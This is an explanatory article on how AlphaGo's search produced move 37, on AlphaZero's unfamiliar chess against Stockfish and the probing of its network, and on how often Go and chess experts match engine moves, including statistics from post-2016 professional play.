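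An untried move's bonus grows with √N, while the bonus of a move that gets every simulation shrinks. A search that runs long enough will therefore try the untried move, however small its prior.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two moves matter. The expected move has a prior of 0.5, and simulations give it an average of 0.04, a 52 percent chance of winning. The surprising move has a prior of 0.0001. It starts with an average of 0, but would average 0.2 if the search tried it. (DeepMind also rescaled the network's probabilities before the search used them, which the example leaves out.)

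| Simulations so far | Total for the expected move | Total for the surprising move | Next simulation goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.288 | 0.005 | expected move |
| 10,000 | 0.065 | 0.050 | expected move |
| 14,700 | 0.061 | 0.061 (just higher) | surprising move |
| 14,701 | 0.061 | 0.230 | surprising move |
| 29,401 | 0.069 | 0.200 | surprising move |

The first 14,700 simulations all go to the expected move. The next one tries the surprising move and gets a good result. From then on, the surprising move's average alone is higher than the expected move's total score, so it gets every later simulation. After 29,401 simulations it has one more visit than the expected move, and AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Hassabis said during the match that AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions a second, so these simulations would take about three seconds.

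AlphaGo needed to rate move 37 above the alternatives, but not far above them, because a low prior mostly delays a move's rise in the search. In the example, suppose the surprising move's average value were 0.06 instead of 0.2, which gives it a 53 percent chance of winning against 52 percent for the alternative. It would still take the lead after about 62,500 simulations, or six seconds. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that the move must have had a very high value to overcome such a low prior, but the formula doesn't require one.

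A low prior is more likely to make the search overlook a strong move when the move's strength is not immediately apparent. If the first simulation of the surprising move had returned a value of −0.1, the search would not have tried it again until about simulation 333,000.

### Lee's move 78

Three days after move 37, with the match already lost, Lee played a move in game 4 that AlphaGo had not predicted. AlphaGo, playing Black, had built a large framework of stones around the centre while Lee took territory elsewhere, and Lee had to break into the framework or lose. His 78th move was a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones, next to the middle of the board. Google gives it the same probability as move 37, one in ten thousand. According to the British Go Association, Hassabis told the BBC that AlphaGo had assigned almost no probability to Lee playing there.

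AlphaGo uses the same formula to guess its opponent's replies. It can try a reply only in the simulations that pass through the black move before it, which are a fraction of the total. In the example above, it would not try a reply with a prior of 0.0001 in the first 14,700 of those simulations. AlphaGo had probably searched the wedge very little, or not at all, when Lee played it.

That can't be the whole explanation, because once the stone was on the board, its prior no longer mattered and AlphaGo searched from the new position. It still replied with a mistake at move 79. According to *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI* (2016), Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well until it became confused at move 87. So AlphaGo's estimate of its chances stayed too high for several moves after the mistake. It had misjudged the fight, and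 the next morning the DeepMind team was still trying to find out what had gone wrong. AlphaGo then played a series of strange moves that lost points, and resigned after move 180.

By game 4, commentators had learned to be careful about judging AlphaGo's strange moves. They wondered whether the odd moves in that game were errors or further plans that would succeed later, and they turned out to be errors. AlphaGo's move 48 in game 5 also looked like an error. Redmond thought it was one, though it lost only about five points, while according to Google's log it may have been "a creative and effective new move". AlphaGo won that game, so the result did not show whether the move was a mistake.

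Experts immediately praised move 78, a wedge. Redmond called it "really brilliant", and people at the press conference heard that Gu Li, one of China's best players, had called it divine. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, describes Redmond going through the variations on the rest day that followed and becoming convinced that the wedge did not work. A reply to apetresc (2016), in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, says that two other professionals, Kim Myungwan and Haylee, who were commentating on another channel, could not make it work against correct responses either.

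If they are right, the move was unsound, but that doesn't make it a bad choice. Lee was behind and simple play would lose, so he needed a problem that AlphaGo might get wrong. The wedge posed one, and it was both the best and the most complicated try available. Solomon, a strong amateur in the same thread, first suggested that it was a bluff but then took this back. A player who bluffs passes up a better move in the hope of a mistake, and Lee had no better move.

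Song Taegon, a Korean 9-dan commentator, concluded that Lee could now read AlphaGo better and expected a much closer final game. The game was closer, and Lee resigned after 280 moves, about two and a half points behind.

### How good was move 37?

Silver says that move 37 was brilliant and "ended up winning the game". The British Go Association says it was apparently the turning point. Regan disagreed before the match was over, citing an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37. Yoo Changhyuk, commentating in Korean, blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was down to 60 seconds a move. Regan also pointed out that nobody except AlphaGo was strong enough to check such verdicts.

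AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a stronger engine, which would have exchanged one pair of moves before playing the same shoulder hit as AlphaGo. David Wu, KataGo's developer, says that modern engines rate other moves in the position about equally, and that their evaluation barely changes over move 37 and the next two or three moves. This suggests that AlphaGo would have been in about as good a position if it had played a more ordinary move.

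The move was very good, but it did not decide the game. Some players argue that it is famous because AlphaGo won, and they are partly right. If AlphaGo had lost, people would probably remember the shoulder hit as the point where the program went wrong, because almost everyone watching thought at first that it was a mistake. People also judged Lee's wedge by the result of the game, until Redmond checked the variations. Even Hassabis relied on the commentators' judgment after game 2 when he called AlphaGo's moves surprising and beautiful, as quoted in American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). Lanctot says that he did not grasp how unexpected the move was until he saw the articles and T-shirts about it.

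The move surprised people while the game was still undecided, so their surprise was not a product of hindsight. Redmond took the stone off the board, Baker fell silent, and Lee took 15 minutes to reply. Lee later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, and that this move changed his mind.

A recent version of KataGo's policy network gives the shoulder hit a probability of about 25 percent before any search, which suggests that depth of calculation was not the reason people missed it. By contrast, 37.Be4 in Kasparov's second game against Deep Blue depended on the engine's eleventh level of search. KataGo's figure is 2,500 times the one from AlphaGo's network, mainly because the two networks learned from different games. AlphaGo's was trained on games between people, who avoid the move, while KataGo's was trained on games against itself.

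Wu adds that there are no critical tactics around the move. A professional can easily see how the next few moves might go and what shapes they would leave. The hard part is judging whether those shapes will be valuable 50 or 100 moves later, and by the rule professionals followed in 2016, they would not be. Lee set the rule aside once AlphaGo had played the move. KataGo ranks his reply, which took him 15 minutes to find, as the best move available.

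## Why did AlphaZero's chess look unfamiliar to players used to strong engines?

Engines had been beating the best chess players for twenty years when DeepMind announced AlphaZero's results in December 2017. Grandmasters no longer expected to beat engines and used them to prepare for human opponents. They also had a settled idea of how engines play. In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (2018), Kasparov recalls the conventional wisdom that machines would approach perfection through "endless dry maneuvering" and mostly draw. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the engine many grandmasters used, often by giving up pawns and pieces for attacks that took many moves to develop.

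### The matches with Stockfish

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games in the first match and drew the rest. 25 of its wins came with White.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the match conditions in a statement that Doggers printed in *AlphaZero Chess*. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its code for spending more time on some positions than others. It was a year-old version, running more parallel searches than anyone had properly tested, with far too little memory for positions it had already examined. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish had no opening book, as Klein reports in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*. He still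 thought AlphaZero would have won if Stockfish had had one, but by a smaller margin.

A year later DeepMind published a longer match that addressed most of these objections. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave each program three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores, as in the engine world championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's results imply a lead of 100 points in the first match and about 52 in the second. Romstad had correctly predicted more draws under normal conditions, though longer thinking time tends to produce more draws anyway.

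AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. The book helped Stockfish, which then won a substantial number of games with White, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018). McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, notes that Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of Stockfish's thinking time.

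The hardware is harder to compare, because the two programs need different kinds of chip. Nakamura described AlphaZero as running on a supercomputer. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* rates each of AlphaZero's four chips as equal to a professional graphics card that performed about as well as a $1,200 consumer one. AlphaZero was the stronger program, though the conditions of the first match exaggerated its lead. The lead of self-taught engines did not last. *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* records a later Stockfish beating AllieStein, another engine with a neural network, by 14 wins to 5 with 81 draws.

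### What Sadler and Regan found in the games

Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster and twice British champion, and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, studied thousands of AlphaZero's games, many of them unpublished, and questioned the people who built it. Their book *Game Changer* (2019) sorts AlphaZero's play into themes.

One unfamiliar feature of AlphaZero's chess was how often it advanced its rook's pawn, the pawn that starts on the a or h column, until it stood beside the enemy king. If Black has castled and the king is on g8, a white pawn on h6 guards g7 and leaves the king less room. *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (Nielsen, 2019) gives a test game in which AlphaZero played h4, h5 and h6 on three consecutive moves after the queens had come off the board, when most players stop thinking about an attack on the king.

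AlphaZero also gave up material for long-term gains, whereas older engines usually sacrificed when they had calculated how to get the material back. Nielsen, who heads the analysis team of the world champion Magnus Carlsen, writes that most experts would have thought it impossible to give Stockfish pawns and pieces for a lasting initiative. In one game he annotates, AlphaZero was a pawn down and spent move after move improving its pieces, without trying to justify the sacrifice. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, another leading grandmaster, told Doggers that in most of the games he had seen, Stockfish evaluated its position as fine for about 20 moves while AlphaZero was winning. Someone following those games with Stockfish would therefore have seen no sign in its evaluations that AlphaZero was winning.

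The sacrifices usually gained activity, meaning that AlphaZero's pieces had many useful squares and its opponent's had few. In a game from the first match, Stockfish retreated its queen to h8, in the corner behind its own king. Sadler's engines still chose that retreat after six hours of analysis. AlphaZero, which already had a pawn on h6, gave up a rook for a knight and put its other rook on f6. The queen could then move only to g7 or f6, and AlphaZero could capture it on either square.

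Nielsen reports that statistics from Sadler and Regan suggest AlphaZero gave much more weight than traditional engines did to the number of squares open to each king. It tended to keep free squares around its own king, where a player would normally want a wall of pawns.

### A pawn given away in an endgame

A game from the 2018 match, which Sadler and Regan call "Endgame class", combines most of these themes. Stockfish played White. After its 31st move, each side had two rooks and six pawns, and Stockfish had a bishop and a knight against AlphaZero's two bishops. AlphaZero's most advanced pawn, on a3, held back Stockfish's pawn on a2. Stockfish's best-placed piece was its knight on d4.

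Sadler, who already knew AlphaZero's play, expected it, as Black, to trade its dark-squared bishop for that knight. The trade would have left Black with a light-squared bishop and White with a dark-squared one, so White's bishop could never have challenged Black's. Black could then have invaded on the light squares and attacked the a2 pawn.

AlphaZero played 31...c5 instead. White's knight retreated to c2, attacking the a3 pawn. AlphaZero ignored the threat and played 32...g5. Sadler had considered the a3 pawn one of Black's strongest assets. White took it, and AlphaZero used the time to push the g-pawn to g4 and then g3.

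Black's pawn on g3 now took the squares f2 and h2 away from White's king on g1. White's knight was at the edge of the board, on a3. AlphaZero, playing Black, no longer had a pawn on the a column, so its rooks could use that column to get into White's position.

White had some active play for the next few moves, and on move 44 it moved its king to f1, aiming to escape via e2. AlphaZero's 46...Bc4+ gave check and covered e2, so the king went back to g1. On move 50 AlphaZero took on a2, winning back the pawn it had given up seventeen moves earlier. Then it exchanged White's more active rook. White's knight reached f6, normally an excellent square deep in Black's half of the board, but from there it could do nothing about Black's c-pawn. Stockfish lost after 57...Bc5.

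Sadler failed to predict AlphaZero's plan, but he could explain it afterwards in ordinary chess terms. He also wrote that his own plan, trading the bishop for the knight, "probably wasn't a bad" one. AlphaZero's win shows that 31...c5 was good, but it doesn't show that the trade would have been worse.

### Where the style came from

Stockfish 8, the version in these matches, scored a position by adding up features such as material, mobility and king safety, each multiplied by a weight that people had set or tuned. AlphaZero's value network had no such list and estimated the expected result of the game. Losing a pawn lowers that estimate only if positions like the new one tend to lead to worse results.

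Matthew Lai of DeepMind explained to Sadler and Regan why this could encourage sacrifices. Traditional engines applied a feature such as mobility in nearly every position, so its weight had to be low enough to do no harm where the feature didn't matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trapped king is worth two pawns to the attacker in one position out of ten and nothing in the other nine. The best single weight is then 0.2 pawns, and an engine using it would never give up a pawn to trap a king. A neural network can learn to tell the positions apart, and would give up a pawn in the one where trapping the king is worth two.

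Self-play probably contributed too. AlphaZero learned from 44 million games against itself over nine hours, with no built-in rule that a pawn is worth keeping or that a king belongs behind a wall of pawns. Chance also shaped its style, so Kasparov went too far when he argued that programs usually reflect the prejudices of their programmers, whereas AlphaZero's style "reflects the truth". When DeepMind trained AlphaZero four times from different random starts, two of the networks strongly preferred one reply to a common opening, the Ruy Lopez, and two strongly preferred another, though theory rates the two replies about equally.

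Finally, AlphaZero used its policy network to guide its search and examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Sadler and Regan show its search at move 30 of another game from 2018, in which AlphaZero had White and a black knight was attacking its bishop on e4. These are its four most likely moves after it had examined 64 positions.

| Move | Probability before search | Share of search so far | Expected score for White |
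|---|---|---|---|
| 30.Bd3 | 29.8% | 19.4% | 60.1% |
| 30.Bf3 | 18.8% | 13.4% | 64.5% |
| 30.c6 | 16.2% | 10.4% | 77.3% |
| 30.d5 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 87.1% |

The two moves that AlphaZero's policy network rated most likely would have taken the bishop to safety. AlphaZero eventually played 30.d5, which left that bishop where it was and opened a diagonal towards Black's king for the other bishop. The policy network had given 30.d5 only a 10% probability, but that was enough for the search to find it quickly.

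AlphaZero scored the whole position at 65.7 percent at this stage, well below the 87.1 percent for 30.d5, because the position's score is an average over everything it has searched. Stockfish would have reported only the value of its best line. Sadler and Regan believe that averaging leads AlphaZero towards positions with many promising continuations, much as a player may choose a position because it feels good. This may partly explain why AlphaZero's chess looked unfamiliar, but the effect should shrink during a long think, as AlphaZero devotes more of its search to the best move.

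AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in all these ways at once, so nobody can tell from the games how much each difference contributed. Even Silver and colleagues write only that its selective search "may" make up for examining fewer positions.

### Looking for human ideas inside the network

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the network had learned anything like the ideas people use. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was a co-author.

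AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. The team took 100,000 positions from human games and had a program score each one for a human concept, such as mobility. Some of the scoring rules came from Stockfish 8, and the team wrote 116 more. They then looked for a weighted sum of one layer's activations that reproduced the scores,

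g(z) = w · z + b

where z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, so that the formula, called a probe, could not become complicated enough to work out the concept for itself. The team tested each probe on positions it had not seen. For concepts with a range of values they measured its success by

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

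A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The team repeated the test for every layer, on copies of the network saved during a million training steps. They also tried to predict each concept from the raw board. If a layer's activations predict the concept better than the board does, the network has already partly computed it.

Probes found many chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. By 64,000 training steps, a probe could predict Stockfish 8's total score from the middle layers with an r² above 0.75. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network computes at least one move ahead before any tree search begins. Probes barely detected other concepts, many about pawns, though the penalty on the probes' weights may have hidden some of those.

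To find out when AlphaZero began to rely on a concept, the team predicted its value network's output from Stockfish's scores. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Before seeing these results, Kramnik found a similar order when he compared copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training, using 100 games for each pair. The copy from 16,000 steps misjudged material in complicated positions. The copy from 32,000 handled material well but misjudged attacks on the king, and later copies were better at judging which attacks would work.

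When the team predicted AlphaZero's evaluation from piece counts alone, the weights settled close to the textbook values, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three. These weights are averages over 100,000 positions, so AlphaZero can value a knight at three pawns on average and still value one stuck at the edge of the board much less. The result can therefore be consistent with the remark in DeepMind's account, *AlphaZero* (2018), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, that AlphaZero appears to place less value on material.

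The probes also showed a difference in how AlphaZero and Stockfish value material. Stockfish 8 adjusts its material score for the position and the combination of pieces on the board. AlphaZero's network matched that score increasingly well early in training, but after about 100,000 steps the match in its later layers worsened. A plain count of each side's pieces remained easy to read from the network throughout. The network therefore still represents which side has more pieces, but it either drops Stockfish's way of valuing them before the final evaluation or stores it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

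Some disagreements had a simpler cause. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all twelve positions where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to account for such captures because the engine's search plays them out before applying it.

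A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. The network might also be representing something that tends to accompany the concept, rather than the concept itself. The team could look only for ideas already written as formulas, so the method would miss an idea that no player had ever had. Kramnik thought there were such ideas. He told Doggers, for *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, that certain patterns meaningful to AlphaZero "actually make little sense for humans", and he suspected that people were missing something important.

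### Was it alien?

In MIT Technology Review's *Alpha Zero’s “Alien” Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI*, Demis Hassabis says that AlphaZero plays in "a third, almost alien, way", unlike either a human or a program. Nielsen told Klein that he had always wondered how a superior species would play chess and now felt he knew.

Other experts found AlphaZero's chess more human than that of the engines they were used to. Kasparov was pleased to see a dynamic, open style like his own. Sadler, quoted by DeepMind, saw a "very human sense of consistent purpose" and said that traditional engines could drift when there was nothing concrete to calculate. He compared the games to the lost notebooks of a great player from the past. Ian Nepomniachtchi, another top grandmaster, however, told Doggers that AlphaZero and the older engines would play similar moves in most situations.

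The first impression also came from a selected sample. DeepMind initially published ten games, all of them wins for AlphaZero, whereas 84 percent of the games in the longer match were draws. Nielsen points out that AlphaZero's tendency to play the Berlin Defence, one of the most solid openings for Black, doesn't fit its reputation as a reckless attacker. It found the Berlin and other common human openings by itself.

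*Game Changer* gives human precedents for its themes. Carlsen pushed his h-pawn at Vasily Ivanchuk's king in 2007, and in 2000 Judit Polgar used her queen to shut in a grandmaster's king and rook. Players recognised these ideas well enough that Carlsen was using them by 2019. AlphaZero was unusual in how often it relied on them, how much material it would sacrifice and how long it would wait to benefit.

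"Alien" is therefore a poor description of most of AlphaZero's chess, though it may fit some of what the network learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, then tested whether grandmasters could learn from such material. The word exaggerates how hard the published games are to understand more than it exaggerates how hard they were to predict. The move 31...c5 took Sadler "completely by surprise", even though he knew AlphaZero's habits better than almost anyone outside DeepMind.

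## How often do experts choose the move the engine would choose?

AlphaGo's move 37 and AlphaZero's 31...c5 are well known because they surprised experts, so researchers can't use them to estimate how often engines surprise experts. They have to count every move in a large number of games instead. They usually measure the match rate, the share of a player's moves that are the same as an engine's first choice. To calculate it, they have the engine search each position in a finished game, then check whether the player made the move it picked.

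### Playing well and guessing well

A match rate measures prediction only indirectly, because the player was trying to win, not to guess the engine's move. Lee Sedol, for example, chose his wedge in game 4 to set AlphaGo a problem. Players also avoid good moves when they doubt they can handle what follows. Someone guessing an engine's move could ignore these concerns and use what they know about the kinds of moves the engine tends to play, so they might do better than their match rate suggests.

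Experts might also be worse at predicting an engine's moves than their match rates suggest. Match rates usually come from games between people, in positions that at least one of the players wanted and knew how to handle. A spectator predicting AlphaZero's moves faces the positions AlphaZero reaches, where it may be a pawn down with no obvious threat. A player's match rate is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for how well they would predict an engine's moves.

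### Has anyone asked experts to predict?

No published study appears to measure how accurately chess or Go experts predict a superhuman engine's next moves. In the closest experiment, researchers taught grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas but asked them to find the best move rather than predict AlphaZero's.

The nearest direct test used beginners and a much simpler game. For *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues recruited 86 people at Oregon State University, none of them studying computer science. The game was noughts and crosses with 36 squares and four in a row to win. Participants watched a small neural network play three games, and most also saw charts of how it had scored each square. On four occasions, they then had to name the square it would take next.

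Ten people were right the first time, three the second time, three the third time and 80 the fourth time. Random guessing among 36 squares would give two or three correct answers each time, so the group did no better than chance on the second and third occasions. Over all four occasions, 28 percent of the guesses were right, compared with 6 percent over the first three.

Koujalgi and colleagues also graded each guess by how highly the network had ranked the chosen square, giving top marks to its four highest-ranked squares. The second and third predictions were nearly all wrong when only exact matches counted, but mostly earned high marks on this scale. People had usually picked a square the network ranked highly, but not the one it ranked first. Experts guessing an engine's moves might well show the same pattern, which can't be seen from a match rate alone.

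*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) describes a method that would reveal more. Its 314 participants watched matches in unfamiliar board games and spread five clicks over the legal moves, so they could show when they were torn between two. But they had to say where the player should move, which is again different from predicting where the player would move. In *Turing Tests in Chess*, 24 chess players tried to tell whether their opponent was a person or one of several engines, including Stockfish at full strength. A player might recognise an engine by its style and still be unable to name its next move.

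### Match rates in Go

In the largest count, Go professionals chose the same move as the engine KataGo about 40 percent of the time. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared 5.8 million of their moves, played between 1950 and 2021, with KataGo's choices, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

Shin Jin-seo of South Korea is the world's top-ranked player. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 on his match with KataGo, 37.5 percent of his moves agree with the engine's suggestions, compared with an average of 28.5 percent. The blog Live in the Future attributes both numbers to data from the Korean Baduk League, South Korea's professional team competition.

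The two percentages probably measure different things. If they measured the same thing, today's best player would agree with the engine less often than the average professional of the past seventy years. That is hard to believe, since he studies with engines for more than ten hours a day. It would also conflict with an analysis cited in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, which found that agreement between people and an engine like AlphaGo's successor has risen steeply since 2017.

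The figures may cover different moves. Shin and colleagues stopped at move 60, while the newspaper doesn't give a range. If the league counts whole games, its figures include middlegame fights and endgames, where agreement may be quite different. Gao, Zhang and Li (2022), in *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)*, analysed 98,525 professional games and found that agreement after 2016 rose much faster in the first 50 moves than later, so a player's rate depends on which moves are counted.

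The match rate also depends on the engine. KataGo's developers have replaced its networks many times, and two versions can choose different moves in the same position. In chess, *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* notes that some engines play more like humans than others, so the same games can give a player a higher match rate with one engine than with another.

The length of the search also affects how often experts match the engine, because an engine's first choice can change as it searches, as Deep Blue's did before it played 37.Be4 against Kasparov. Shin and colleagues had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations for each decision. Gao and colleagues used 100, and raised this to 1,000 only where a move had changed the evaluation sharply.

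Shin Jin-seo's 37.5 percent and the 28.5 percent average are easier to compare with each other, provided the league used the same engine and settings for everyone. The gap of nine percentage points means that in a game where he plays 120 moves, he would choose the engine's move about eleven more times than an average professional would.

Go players can have a low match rate and still play good moves. The four corners of an empty board are equivalent, so a player who starts in the upper right loses nothing if the engine would have chosen the lower left. In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead used the engine Leela Zero to measure how much professionals' moves lowered their win rate. Over the first 30 moves of games from 2015 to 2019, the average move left the player's win rate 2.01 percentage points lower than Leela Zero's choice would have.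 If about 60 percent of those moves differed from the engine's, as in the KataGo study, each differing move lowered the win rate by a little over three points on average.

### Match rates in chess

In chess, how often a player's moves match an engine's can be a poor measure of skill. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared people's moves with those of many versions of Leela Chess Zero, and no version matched more than 46 percent. One strong version was tested against the moves of players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 and matched 40 percent in each group, even though, by the Elo formula, a player rated 1900 should score 99 percent against one rated 1100.

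Those chess club players also have the same match rate as the Go professionals, so match rates can't be compared between the two games. Go has far more legal moves per position, and chess has more positions where one move is obviously necessary.

The neural networks that Ye and colleagues trained on Stockfish's choices agreed with it more often as the networks got stronger. Among people, however, players rated 1100 had a match rate no lower than players rated 1900. This may be because the two groups face different positions. Weak players leave pieces undefended, which gives their opponents more chances to make an obvious good move.

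The international chess federation uses a system designed by Kenneth Regan to look for players who secretly get moves from an engine. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) explains that the system measures how far the engine's best move is ahead of the alternatives in each position. From these gaps and the player's skill, it calculates the probability r that an honest player would choose the engine's move. r is high when one move is far better than the rest, but low when several are nearly equal, because even a very strong player then has no good reason to prefer the engine's choice.

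Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of matches. The system compares this with the actual number, M, by calculating

z = (M − Σr) / √(Σ r(1 − r))

where Σ means a sum over all the positions. The bottom half of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference. In practice, a z of around 4 raises a flag.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest player finds the engine's move 95 percent of the time when it is obvious and 35 percent of the time otherwise. Two such players each match the engine in 60 out of 100 positions.

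| | Player with few obvious moves | Player with many obvious moves |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious positions | 10 | 30 |
| Other positions | 90 | 70 |
| Expected matches | 41 | 53 |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| z for 60 matches | 4.2 | 1.7 |

The same 60 percent match rate would lead to an investigation of one player but be fairly ordinary for the other. Match rates would need a similar correction before they could be used to judge how well experts anticipate engines, and the Go figures above don't have one.

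Turk and Polson object that even the corrected total ignores which moves the player got right. A cheat could use an engine only in the hardest positions, then play a few bad moves in easy ones to bring the total back to normal. They demonstrate this with simulated players, so it is unclear how often real cheats do it, but the arithmetic is sound. The objection also applies to prediction, since an expert who foresaw an engine's hardest moves and missed some routine ones could score the same as one who foresaw only the routine ones.

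Cheating also distorts the data. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) collected games by the highest-rated accounts on Lichess, a free chess site with its own rating scale. Between 76 and 98 percent of the material from accounts rated above 3000 came from declared engines or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. A match rate computed without removing these accounts would mostly measure how often engines agree with each other.

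Carlson worked on the reverse problem, a program that predicts people's moves. In blitz games by verified humans rated above 3000, the best earlier program predicted the player's move 60.1 percent of the time. Carlson's program added Stockfish's evaluations of the likely moves and reached 66.1 percent. Both rates are well above Leela's 46 percent, because programs trained on human games learn people's habits, including their mistakes. An expert who studied one engine for long enough might likewise learn to predict its moves more often than they would choose the same moves themselves.

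Programs that predict human moves are much more accurate on some types of move than others. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), another program correctly predicted 56 percent of all human moves, compared with about 74 percent of castling moves and 87 percent of pawn promotions.

### Ten right guesses in a row

Suppose that an expert could predict an engine's move 40 percent of the time, the match rate in the large Go study. If every guess had the same chance and none affected the others, the chance of ten correct guesses in a row would be

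0.4^10 ≈ 0.000105

or about one in ten thousand. On this reckoning, an expert with a respectable success rate could almost never follow an engine's plan for ten moves.

But easy moves come in clusters. In a long exchange of captures, each reply may be forced, and a spectator who gets one right will probably get the next few right too. A quiet position with five reasonable plans may remain difficult for several moves. Suppose that half of all ten-move stretches are easy, with a 70 percent chance on each move, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. The average is still 40 percent, but the chance of ten correct guesses in a randomly chosen stretch is now

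½ × 0.7^10 + ½ × 0.1^10 ≈ 0.014

or about one in 71. Nearly all the successful runs would come from the easy stretches. If every stretch instead had five easy moves and five hard ones, the chance would fall to about one in 600,000. The average rate alone can't tell us which of these is closest to the truth.

An expert's guesses also depend on each other because they rest on the same understanding of the game. A spectator who recognizes the plan behind the engine's moves can often name several of the moves that carry it out, while one who has misjudged a fight will keep expecting the wrong moves until they see their mistake on the board.

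### Where people and engines part

In the opening, professionals often choose different moves from KataGo but seldom lose much by doing so. For *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to check 200 professional games played since 2016. They counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points, and looked only at games that were still close, with both sides' win rates between 10 and 90 percent. There were almost no errors in the first 40 moves. The error rate rose to between 5 and 10 percent from move 80 to 150, and approached 15 percent between moves 170 and 190.

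The 40 percent match rate for the first 60 moves makes the opening look like a greater weakness than it is, because most of the disagreements are probably between moves of similar value. A disagreement late in the game is more likely to be a mistake. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that complexity, tiredness and lack of time could contribute to the late errors, but their data can't separate these causes. They stopped analysing each game once one side was clearly ahead, so the late figures come only from games that stayed close.

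Engines can also be hard to predict when they are winning, because many of them maximise their chance of victory rather than their margin. With a win rate above 90 percent, they may give up points to make the position safer, so a spectator who looks for the move that gains the most points would predict them badly. In games between various tournament engines, 21 percent of all moves lost more than three points by KataGo's count, against 5 percent for the professionals. Some of the engines' moves were desperate tries by the losing side in positions where a person would have resigned. In close positions, the engines lost that many points less often than the professionals did, on 2.1 percent of moves against 4.4 percent.

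The tournament engines also played farther from the previous move than professionals did, and less often right next to the opponent's stones. This fits the common complaint that engines leave a fight when a person expects them to continue it. But Leela Zero's games were close to the professionals' on both measures, so not every strong engine plays this way.

In chess, the best evidence on the types of position where experts choose the engine's move is indirect and comes from Carlson's program. For players rated above 2800, Carlson gave the program Stockfish's evaluations, which improved its predictions modestly for players rated up to 2900 and a great deal for those above 3000. The evaluations helped most when the natural-looking move failed to a tactic and the player avoided it. The strongest players therefore often see the same refutations as the engine, even in blitz. Sadler's failure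 to foresee 31...c5 was different, because the bishop trade he expected was probably a good move too.

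## Did professional Go players improve after AlphaGo?

Three large studies that used engines to score professional Go players' moves found that opening play improved after 2016. One of them found almost no change over the previous 66 years. The improvement per move is small and fades as the game goes on. Critics question whether players understand the opening better or have only memorised the patterns engines play most often.

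### Scoring 5.8 million moves

The largest study, of the first 60 moves of games since 1950, is the one that supplied the 40 percent match rate. In it, Shin and colleagues also measured how much each departure from KataGo's choice cost the player. Their decision quality index for a move is

index = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

Suppose KataGo estimates that a player has a 52 percent chance of winning with KataGo's move and a 49 percent chance with the move the player made. The index is 100 − (52 − 49) = 97. A player who chooses KataGo's move scores 100.

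The team took each player's median score for each year, then estimated how far each year's scores were above or below those of 1950. They adjusted for who was playing, so that a year would not look better only because stronger players took part. They had expected gradual improvement before 2016, but scores stayed nearly flat until then and rose sharply afterward.

In *AI makes humans better*, the forum user Knotwilg translates a press report with approximate figures. The yearly values stayed between −0.2 and 0.2 until 2015 and averaged 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. These must be differences from 1950, since the index is close to 100. If so, a typical move in the later period gave away about 0.7 percentage points less than one in 1950.

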